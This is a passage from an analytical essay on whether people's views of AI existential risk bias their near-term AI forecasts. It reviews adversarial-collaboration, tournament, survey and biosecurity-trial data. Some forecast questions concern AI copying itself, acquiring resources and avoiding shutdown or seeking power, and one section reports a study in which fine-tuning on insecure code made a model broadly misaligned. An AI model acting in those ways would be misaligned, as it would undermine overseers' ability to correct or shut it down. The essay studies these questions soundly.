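Shah's notes show how one person reached a forecast, but testing whether risk views bias near-term forecasts more generally requires many people's answers to the same questions. Researchers have to check whether risk optimists and pessimists give different forecasts and, once the questions resolve, whether a person's risk view predicts the direction of their errors. Several studies since 2022 provide evidence about the differences, but there is much less evidence about the errors because most of the questions that produce strong disagreement have not yet resolved.

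### Two opposed groups

The most detailed comparison comes from a study in April and May 2023, in which Rosenberg and colleagues brought together eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants. The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree look together for evidence that would change their minds. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

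The sceptics and the concerned group hardly changed their views on risk. The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because policymakers had begun to respond to AI, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

The participants also made 37 forecasts about specific developments, all but one of which resolve by 2030. These are some of the median probabilities:

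| Development by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| Developers disable an AI that cost at least $10 million because it sought power | 30% | 5% |
| Four peer-reviewed examples show AI models pursuing instrumentally convergent goals | 65% | 14% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 5% |
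| A capable language model never describes violence, whatever the prompt | 10% | 5% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | 20% | 3% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% |
| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten phone apps | 20% | 5% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% |

The sceptics gave much lower probabilities than the concerned group to alarming findings, as risk optimists with risk-view bias would. But that bias should also lead optimists to give higher probabilities to reassuring findings, and the sceptics did not. They gave the same probability as the concerned group to a solution to the alignment problem. They gave a lower probability to the model that never describes violence, which several concerned participants thought would show real progress in understanding language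 models.

The oddest case is the question of whether the five researchers, who include Shah and Christiano, would become much less worried. By the concerned group's median figures, the chance of this is about 4% if catastrophe eventually occurs and 26% if it doesn't. Anyone who accepted those figures and thought catastrophe very unlikely should have said about 26%, but the sceptics said 3%. Their forecast was lower than the concerned group's, although on those figures their lower estimate of the risk should have made it higher, and hope would also have raised it. Perhaps they thought that alignment researchers would stay worried whatever happened.

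The concerned group's median was higher on 30 of the 37 forecasts, equal on three and lower on four. On the 36 that resolve by 2030, it was higher by an average of 14 percentage points. Most of the questions asked whether something new would happen, so a general expectation of change would raise the answers to nearly all of them, whether or not the development was welcome. Such an expectation fits these results better than a tendency to expect good or bad news, and it is consistent with the sceptics' own explanation that the world usually changes slowly.

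The mathematics question is one of the few exceptions, and both groups' medians already seem far too low. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems by October 2026. The more worried group gave the lower median.

Participants answered two of the questions twice, once in about ten minutes and once, with slightly different wording, in about an hour. On the METR question, the concerned group's median fell from 40% in the quick version to 25% in the slow one, while the sceptics' stayed at 1%. On whether AI would cause two separate events that killed large and growing numbers of people, the concerned group's median fell from 9% to 5%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.2% to 0.25%. Quick answers may depend more than slow ones on a person's general attitude. These results give a reason to test that idea, but with only two questions and 22 people, they aren't evidence for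 it.

### What an answer would be worth

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know which of these questions mattered to each side's risk view. They measured a question's *value of information*, which is how much a person expects its answer to tell them about existential catastrophe. The measure uses the logarithmic score. If someone gives catastrophe a probability *p*, the score they expect to get is

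*S*(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

This is zero for someone who is certain and lowest for someone at 50%. Suppose they give a near-term event a probability *c*, and would move to *p*₁ if it happened and to *p*₀ if it didn't. The value of finding out is the improvement they expect in their score:

*cS*(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*)*S*(*p*₀) − *S*(*p*).

In one of the study's examples, a forecaster sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI does show this, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Her expected score is −0.500 now and −0.490 once she knows the answer. Learning whether the catastrophe itself would happen would raise her score to zero, so learning the answer to the AI question gives her about 2% of the largest possible expected improvement.

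A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% already expects a score of −0.008 and has little to gain, so Rosenberg and colleagues also report each value as a percentage of that person's maximum. The most informative question on the list was worth 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic.

Among the questions that resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from one about whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's top question was the one about the five alignment researchers, which was worth 2.4% of the maximum to the group's median member and nothing to the median sceptic. The sceptics' top question was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people expect those they trust to change their minds only for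 good reasons, though pressure to agree with peers could have the same effect.

A second measure, the *value of discrimination*, estimates how much closer an answer would bring two people's forecasts. The METR question scored highest for a typical pair, but even its expected effect was small. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). If METR reported the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, which would widen the gap. If METR didn't report them, Yael would come down to 19.4%. Between them they gave the report about a 22% chance, so on average the gap would shrink by about 5%. Nearly all the expected agreement comes from pessimists lowering their forecasts if the dangerous abilities aren't reported.

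Learning whether the researchers had halved their risk estimates would probably widen the gap between Riley and Claire. Riley, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley gave the halving a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, so both expected the outcome that would raise Riley's estimate.

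These measures also help with the question of bias, although Rosenberg and colleagues did not design them for that. Six questions had no value of information for the median person in either group. If learning an answer would not change someone's probability of catastrophe, then the event must be equally likely with or without a catastrophe, and the justified difference is zero. Yet on five of the six the two groups' medians were far apart:

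| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing before release | 80% | 10% | 70 |
| Four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence | 65% | 14% | 51 |
| At least 40 of 100 experts in other fields agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would seek resources and self-preservation | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 15 |
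| AI alone writes review articles and top-ten apps | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| Democrats and Republicans differ twofold on whether AI is a top priority | 20% | 20% | 0 |

Differences in p(doom) cannot justify these gaps by themselves. The remaining explanations are common causes, differences in knowledge, and bias. Knowledge could explain much of the gaps. An AI safety researcher in 2023 may have followed the debate about testing rules more closely than a generalist had, and one concerned participant said that instrumental convergence would not be very difficult to demonstrate. Some participants may also have written "no change" because it was the easiest response to give in a ten-minute answer, and would have updated after more thought.

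### Agreement in a larger group

The participants in that study came from opposite ends of the range of opinion, and the organisers picked questions that seemed likely to bear on AI risk. Both choices would tend to widen the gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a broader sample of people and questions. Its 169 participants, superforecasters and experts in various fields, answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate change. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

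Their near-term forecasts were much more alike. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the tournament's report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI. If people's views on risk influenced all their forecasts, the two groups should have disagreed on many of these indicators. They mostly did not, so any large effect is probably limited to questions closely related to danger.

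Participants who rated AI as more dangerous also tended to rate nuclear weapons and biological threats as more dangerous. A forecaster's p(doom) may therefore reflect their general beliefs or habits as much as anything specific to AI. These participants may believe that societies cope badly with emergencies, which would be a legitimate reason to worry about all three risks. Or they may feel that the world is generally unsafe, or tend to choose larger numbers when asked about rare events.

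How people handle very small numbers strongly affects their answers. In a survey of the public discussed in comments on the same announcement, asking for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. One of the institute's staff wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected tournament participants to be less susceptible. Even so, some apparent differences in risk views may come from how people write down "very unlikely". Such errors make the link between risk views and near-term forecasts look weaker than it is.

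In Field's survey, the experts least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with safety research. Familiarity is therefore a *confounder*, something related to both risk views and forecasts that can make one seem to affect the other when it doesn't.

Suppose that forecasters who know the safety literature are neither too high nor too low on average when forecasting alarming results, and that those who don't know it are too low by 10 points, whatever their views on risk. If 80% of risk pessimists and 30% of risk optimists know the literature, the pessimists will be too low by 2 points on average and the optimists by 7. A researcher who compared only these averages would see a five-point gap that looks like bias from optimism but comes entirely from the difference in knowledge.

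In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics read a long series of essays on AI risk and other recommended material, and questioned specialists in three seminars. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. They still disagreed, so ignorance of the arguments cannot be the main reason. But the sceptics may have known less about which experiments AI laboratories were planning, and that knowledge matters more for near-term forecasts.

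### Who was wrong about AI by 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, and four of them concerned results on AI tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
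| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The group with the lower estimates of AI risk did much worse, but that doesn't show that optimism about risk caused the errors.

Superforecasters and experts differ in many ways besides their risk views. Experts know more about AI, and those who took part were an unusual selection. According to the comments on the tournament's announcement, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

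The four results are also far from independent, because all of them depended on language models improving faster than most people expected. A higher mathematics score is neither clearly reassuring nor clearly alarming, so it's hard to say whether optimism about risk should have raised or lowered the forecast.

The climate questions point to a different explanation. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. The experts predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected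 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

The near-zero correlation between individual forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk comes closer to a fair test. It is good evidence that neither risk optimists nor risk pessimists were generally better forecasters. But it is weak evidence about whether optimism or pessimism about risk biases AI forecasts, partly because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and accuracy scores don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low.

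Suppose Ines gives a 10% chance to each of 200 alarming results, Tomas gives each one 35%, and 45 of them appear. Ines's forecasts are on average 12.5 percentage points too low and Tomas's are 12.5 points too high, but both have a Brier score of about 0.19. If optimists forecast like Ines and pessimists like Tomas, risk views would not correlate with accuracy but would predict the direction of every forecaster's average error.

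In a bet on nearly the same event as the tournament's Olympiad question, Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16% and Christiano gave 8%. The tournament's experts gave 8.6% and its superforecasters 2.3%. Yudkowsky, who was the most pessimistic about catastrophe, therefore made the best forecast, and the superforecasters, who were the least worried, made the worst. The gold medal at most doubled the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view of AI progress. A failure would have raised the odds in favour of Christiano's view by only about a tenth, because he gave failure a 92% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. Neither outcome could have shown whether worry or hope affected their two forecasts.

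### A survey of mostly worried people

A better test would ask people for both their views on risk and AI forecasts that resolve within a year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that came close to this. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025, including five benchmark scores, OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were, AI companies' revenue, and public concern about AI. They also estimated how likely advanced AI was to be extremely bad for humanity in the long run.

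Binksmith and colleagues charted the forecasts on each question separately for groups with different risk views, and planned to compare the groups' accuracy. Epoch AI's analysis of the results compares accuracy by timelines instead. On the benchmarks, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time (p = 0.39). People with short timelines may worry more about risk on average, but the comparison does not separate the worried from the unworried among them.

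Comparing risk views would have been difficult in any case because the sample included few risk optimists. Three quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Answers to most of the questions were positively correlated. Someone who expected high scores in programming would tend to expect high scores in mathematics, and probably higher revenue too. A belief in fast progress easily explains this correlation, which means the survey holds less independent evidence than you would expect from the number of questions.

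The respondents forecast benchmark scores well, except on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. Epoch AI found that many of those who gave reasons thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might bring unwelcome scrutiny. Distrust can therefore affect forecasts in a way that the psychological experiments did not suggest. A pessimist who believes that AI companies hide bad news will expect fewer alarming reports from them, even while believing that the models are more dangerous.

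Other results also don't fit the simple idea that pessimists expect too much bad news. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' hacking ability, 65% for their ability to act autonomously, and 30% for their usefulness in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so any forecast below 100% would have been too low, and the result can't show that the respondents were biased towards reassurance. But they plainly didn't exaggerate the danger on the weapons question.

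They also underestimated revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Of the 111 people who gave a range they were 80% sure of, only 58% included the right answer.

But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about as many as named education or crime at the time, and the share was about 0.6%. Some of those with the highest forecasts had predicted that job losses and worry about AI safety would draw public attention to the subject. People who are worried about AI might make this error because they assume that others soon will be too. But Epoch AI suggests that technologists tend to overestimate how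 much everyone else thinks about technology, and a technologist with no fear of AI could make the same mistake. The survey had no comparable group of risk optimists, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

Recent news affected forecasts more than any of these attitudes plausibly could. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. A study that happened to recruit its optimists in early December and its pessimists in January would have found a large but false effect of risk views.

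### The record in 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. It continues to find that most respondents underestimate AI progress. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

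In the spring of 2026, the panel predicted the length of the tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability at the end of the year, measured by the time they take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

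By then, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did on a related question. They predicted that AI would reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts predicted 2030 and the public 2037. Superforecasters were also the most positive about AI, with 70% predicting a good overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. So in 2026 the groups with more positive views of AI expected faster progress, whereas in 2022 the less worried superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts.

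A positive view of AI's effect on one country isn't the same as a low p(doom), and the panel's membership differs from the tournament's. Still, the pattern should not have reversed so easily if a favourable attitude had a fixed effect on capability forecasts. Superforecasters may have learned from several years of forecasts that were too low. In the nine months after the panel's first survey, the superforecasters who had taken part in it raised their estimates of AI's importance by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

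Todd scored a wider range of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic about its speed. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

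One of the most accurate forecasts Todd found was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate its own development and soon becomes dangerous. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario described. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The good forecasts of this period therefore came both from people who sell AI and from people who warn about it. The two groups agree on little else, but both expected fast progress, and that was enough to make their forecasts more accurate than almost everyone else's.

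### How large the effect could be

No study has yet measured risk-view bias directly, but the available data give a rough sense of its possible size. On questions selected for their relevance to AI risk, the medians of groups from opposite ends of the range of opinion differed by about 14 points on average. That gap combines everything that separated the two groups, including the justified difference, beliefs about the pace of change, knowledge and bias. The bias alone could be larger than 14 points, because other differences could have partly offset it. On the tournament's 45 broader indicators, the most and least worried participants largely agreed, so a large bias there is unlikely unless something else offset it.

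Capability forecasts have been off by much more than this, and people with very different views on risk have made the same errors. Correcting for the common tendency to expect too little progress will improve predictions of next year's benchmark scores more than adjusting for p(doom).

On questions about alarming and reassuring findings from safety research, the forecasts of opposed groups differ by anywhere from zero to more than 50 percentage points, and hardly any of the questions have resolved. Even if they all had, there would be too few to detect a small bias. Suppose one in five of the alarming results asked about occurs, so that each outcome has a standard deviation of 0.4. With four independent questions, the uncertainty in a group's average error is 20 points. Laboratory studies of wishful thinking would suggest a bias of about four points. To detect a bias of that size, a researcher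 would want to reduce the uncertainty to two points, which would require 400 independent questions.

Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute says it will then be much clearer which side's near-term forecasts were accurate. If AI keeps changing quickly, the concerned group will probably look better on most of them, because it gave higher probabilities to almost every kind of change. That result would show that optimism about risk biased the sceptics' forecasts only if their probabilities were too low by a clearly larger margin on the alarming questions than on the reassuring ones.

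## Forecasts of safety experiments

Some AI safety questions resolve long before 2030 because they ask for the result of a single study. Forecasters answer before seeing the data, and anyone can compare their answers with the result a few months later. Research teams have collected such forecasts for a laboratory trial, a virology test, an odd finding about how models generalise and a measure of resistance to attack.

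### Beginners in a laboratory

Biosecurity researchers worry that a language model could teach laboratory skills to someone who wants to start an epidemic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks without human help. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading mid-2025 models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The main measure was the share of each group that completed three core tasks.

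Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these shares before the results came in. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
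| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four people with access to models finished the core tasks, but the median forecast implied about 21. Without models, five finished and the median forecast implied nine. The median forecasts were therefore too high by about 22 and 5 percentage points, respectively. Superforecasters came closest, but the three groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time.

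The forecasts for the internet-only group help separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about beginners, because a forecaster's opinion of AI shouldn't affect how many people they expect to succeed without it. The virologists' median for that group was more than four times the actual figure, which means much of their error had nothing to do with language models. Going by the medians, the virologists expected models to add ten percentage points to the success rate, and the superforecasters expected eight.

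The forecasts look better when judged by the relative benefit they imply. The overall medians imply that a model would roughly double a beginner's chance of success. The trial can't rule that out, because it had only nine successes across the two groups and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 76% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Although the forecasters were plainly wrong about how many people with models would finish, they may not have been far wrong about the relative benefit.

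Some of the trial's participants also expected a lot from models. Over the eight weeks, participants without access to models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while those with access became less convinced that models were helping.

### What the forecasters concluded about outbreaks

The 77 forecasters also estimated the probability that in 2028 humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them learned the results of the trial and answered again. Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but by their figures only 26 did, while 30 made no change and nine raised their estimates. The median for the 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

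These estimates are the closest the study comes to measuring views on risk, though an outbreak of that size would fall far short of extinction and might not involve AI. The median initial estimate among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately was 0.18%, a little lower than for the whole group, but answers varied widely in both groups. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters and none was a virologist, so the difference may have come from their professions.

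The rules of probability alone would justify almost no link between the two forecasts. A quarter of the forecasters put the chance of an outbreak at 1% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.005% or less. Two forecasters who gave 1% and 0.005% but otherwise agreed should differ by no more than one percentage point on the probability of any trial result. A stronger link would need a common cause, such as a belief about *tacit knowledge*, the skill acquired only through practice. Biologists disagree about how much it matters. Someone who thinks it matters a great deal should expect beginners to fail in the laboratory and few people to be capable of causing an outbreak.

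The forecasters treated the trial as relevant to the risk of an outbreak. When they imagined a repeat in which 25% of people with models and 5% of people without them succeeded, their median outbreak estimate rose to 0.7%. They didn't expect such a result soon. After learning the trial's results, they predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

### A virology test that a model passed early

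An earlier group of forecasters had made the opposite mistake. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most respondents expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, and models had probably also reached another ability listed in the survey.

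The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and said it would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. The generalists gave similar answers. If people had updated as this group said they would, estimates should have risen about fivefold once o3 passed the test. But in Parry and colleagues' first survey, run after o3's result, the median was still 0.3%. Different people took part and the definition of an outbreak was slightly wider, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update. People may find a warning sign more alarming when they imagine it than when it arrives.

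The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues were hopeful about safeguards. In a scenario where AI had given half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, the median expert thought two safeguards would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Someone biased towards optimism would expect dangerous abilities to arrive late and safeguards to work well. The expectation about abilities was wrong in this case, but nobody can check the one about safeguards yet.

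### A real result among invented ones

The biology forecasters knew which events they were predicting. Owain Evans, who leads the safety research group Truthful AI, and his colleagues used a different method before publishing their 2025 paper on emergent misalignment. After they trained a model on insecure code, it gave clearly misaligned answers to 6% of the questions they had chosen in advance, while the original model almost never gave such answers.

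Evans and his colleagues showed AI researchers and safety researchers a list of possible experimental results that included this one, and asked them to judge each. Evans told Filan (2025), in a podcast interview, that people "really did not predict this kind of thing". In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he knew of no theory that had predicted it. The team found the effect by accident while testing whether models could describe their own habits, and Evans was sceptical at first.

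A survey after publication would have been nearly useless because people misremember what they expected. Asking only about the real result before publication would also have failed. Few people would think to ask whether training a model on insecure code makes it praise Nazis unless they had seen it happen, so the question would have revealed the answer. Including the real result in a list of plausible ones helps hide it, because the researchers might have made up any strange item.

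The other items on the list also give a baseline. Suppose Ines gives the real result a 10% chance. If she gives every item about 10%, her answer shows only that she is cautious. If she gives the others 50% on average, she considers this result especially unlikely.

The method probably understates how much a result would have surprised people, because reading about a possible result leads them to consider it. It also works only if the invented items are strange enough that the real one doesn't stand out. It can't show whether people are too optimistic or too pessimistic in general, because the invented experiments have no outcomes to compare with their answers.

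Evans does not separate risk optimists from risk pessimists when describing the respondents' reaction. But the group included safety researchers, whose work gives them reason to expect models to go wrong, and they also failed to predict the result.

The result was not clearly bad news. Filan points out that Yudkowsky welcomed it despite his pessimism about existential risk. If a few bad examples can make a model generally worse, a few good ones might make it generally better. Evans was more worried, partly because earlier models probably had the same tendency and no one had noticed.

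### The Hypermind contest

An older contest included a forecast of a property that matters for safety. In August 2021, a machine-learning research group offered prizes on the forecasting site Hypermind for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Three of these measured ability. The fourth measured *robustness*, which here means how often a system still identifies a picture correctly after an attacker has altered it slightly to cause a mistake. Some 60 to 70 people took part, and these were the first year's results:

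| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Robustness to altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The forecasters underestimated progress on all three measures of ability and overestimated progress on robustness. The group's leader found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI's abilities were improving faster than its safety.

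Optimism about risk could have produced the forecasters' error on robustness, but that error was only four points on one question, and the result fell within their 90% range. The mathematics and exam results fell well outside their 90% ranges, and the mathematics score was close to what they had expected for 2025. Because their errors on other questions were so much larger, the robustness error is weak evidence of any bias.

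### Predicting safety tests before running them

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes that developers predict the results of their own safety tests, which could produce many more forecasts of this kind. In a *prediction evaluation*, a developer studies a model's results on one set of tests and then predicts how it will do on a second set, without running those tests. A judge compares the predictions with the results of the second set.

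Chan gives the example of a regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release. The regulator describes a second set of tests to the developer's staff in a monitored room and asks them to predict a yes or no result for each. If the staff do little better than chance, they don't understand how the model behaves in new situations, and the regulator has a reason to demand more testing or block the release. An independent group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size, could provide a baseline.

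The direction of the errors matters because underestimating a dangerous ability may lead to the release of a harmful model. But if the regulator penalised underestimates more heavily, developers would have a reason to exaggerate, much as Tomas did out of caution. Chan suggests grading the reasoning as well as the answer, or penalising developers who repeatedly overestimate.

If forecasters also stated their views on risk, a few rounds could show whether optimists and pessimists err in different directions. But the results would be far from independent, as with benchmark questions. Chan also recognises that people may be so bad at predicting test results that comparing forecasters would reveal little.

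### Expertise and unfamiliar studies

Superforecasters predicted the results of the laboratory trial better than experts did, but experts did better on AI benchmarks in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Both times, the superforecasters expected less from AI than the experts did. This helped them in the trial, where models turned out to be of little use, and hurt them in the tournament, where models improved quickly. These two cases are not enough to establish whether forecasting skill or expert knowledge is more useful in general.

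Unfamiliarity better explains the errors on the laboratory trial. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and they were either short or had at most ten participants, so forecasters had few past results to guide them. They knew much more about tests taken at a computer, where models can help beginners a lot. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A forecaster who expected laboratory work to follow the same pattern would have predicted a large benefit.

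Forecasters made a similar mistake about software. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Economists predicted that the tools would cut the time needed by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, but the tools increased it by 19%. One of the trial's researchers, quoted by Simon Willison, said that forecasters were far too optimistic even after learning how experienced the programmers were. The slowdown applies only to the tools of that period. METR (2026) considers the data from its follow-up unreliable, mainly because more programmers now refuse to join a study that would make them work without AI.

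Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people in trials, both with programming faster, which most people would welcome, and with beginners learning to reconstruct viruses, which few would. They underestimated how well models working alone would score on benchmarks, both in mathematics, a welcome ability, and in solving virology problems, a worrying one. The direction of the errors thus depended on the kind of study. Bias from views about risk would instead make it depend on whether the news was good or bad.

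### Whether the errors fit risk-view bias

Biased optimists should expect too much good news about safety, and biased pessimists too much bad news. The table shows whose bias would fit each of the four forecasts about safety:

| Possible result | Kind of news | Forecasts | Whose bias would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners succeed in the laboratory with a model's help | Bad | Too high | Pessimists' |
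| A model matches leading virologists on a test | Bad | Too low | Optimists' |
| Training on insecure code causes wider misbehaviour | Bad, to most people | Too low | Optimists' |
| Image systems resist attack | Good | Slightly too high | Optimists' |

Three of the four errors fit a bias towards optimism. If each error were equally likely to go either way, at least three would fit about 31% of the time. The choice of studies also affects the count. Evans's team ran its survey because it already had a surprising result, and a team whose model behaved as expected would have had little reason to run one.

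Not all the forecasters were optimists. Most respondents in the survey that Epoch AI analysed were worried about AI, but they didn't anticipate OpenAI's rating for weapons, so pessimists can also miss bad news. Superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk in earlier studies, but they expected too many successes in the laboratory trial, whereas optimism bias should have made them expect too few.

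These figures don't separate optimists about AI risk from pessimists, so they are not good evidence that either view biased the forecasts, though they can't rule it out. Parry and colleagues do not group their forecasters this way, and neither does the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2025 biology study. The Hypermind figures describe all the contestants together.

The laboratory trial could provide a more direct test, because the same 77 people forecast both its results and the risk of an outbreak. Researchers could calculate how much each forecaster expected AI to help by subtracting their forecast for participants with only the internet from their forecast for participants with AI models. They could then check whether forecasters who were more worried about outbreaks expected a larger benefit, and whether that still held among forecasters who agreed about the importance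 of tacit knowledge.

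## Methods for separating risk views from forecasts

Wording questions carefully can keep risk views from affecting some forecasts. Forecasters can then check their own reasoning, and analysts can look for any bias that remains.

### Questions that catastrophe doesn't decide

Shah's question about AI researchers resolved as "after 2100" if AI killed everyone first, so forecasters who thought extinction more likely had to put more probability on that answer. He could have avoided this by asking for the chance of agreement by 2100 if no existential catastrophe happens before then.

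This wording doesn't remove every effect of the risk view. Suppose Tomas thinks humanity is more likely to survive if researchers take the danger seriously. If he assumes that humanity has survived to 2100, he should raise his probability that researchers agreed. Ines expects humanity to survive either way, so assuming survival should hardly change her answer.

Excluding catastrophe from forecasts makes little difference for questions that resolve within a few years, because even most pessimists don't expect one that soon. Risk views can still affect those forecasts through beliefs about what AI is like and how fast it will improve, so researchers also need to ask forecasters about those beliefs.

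### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

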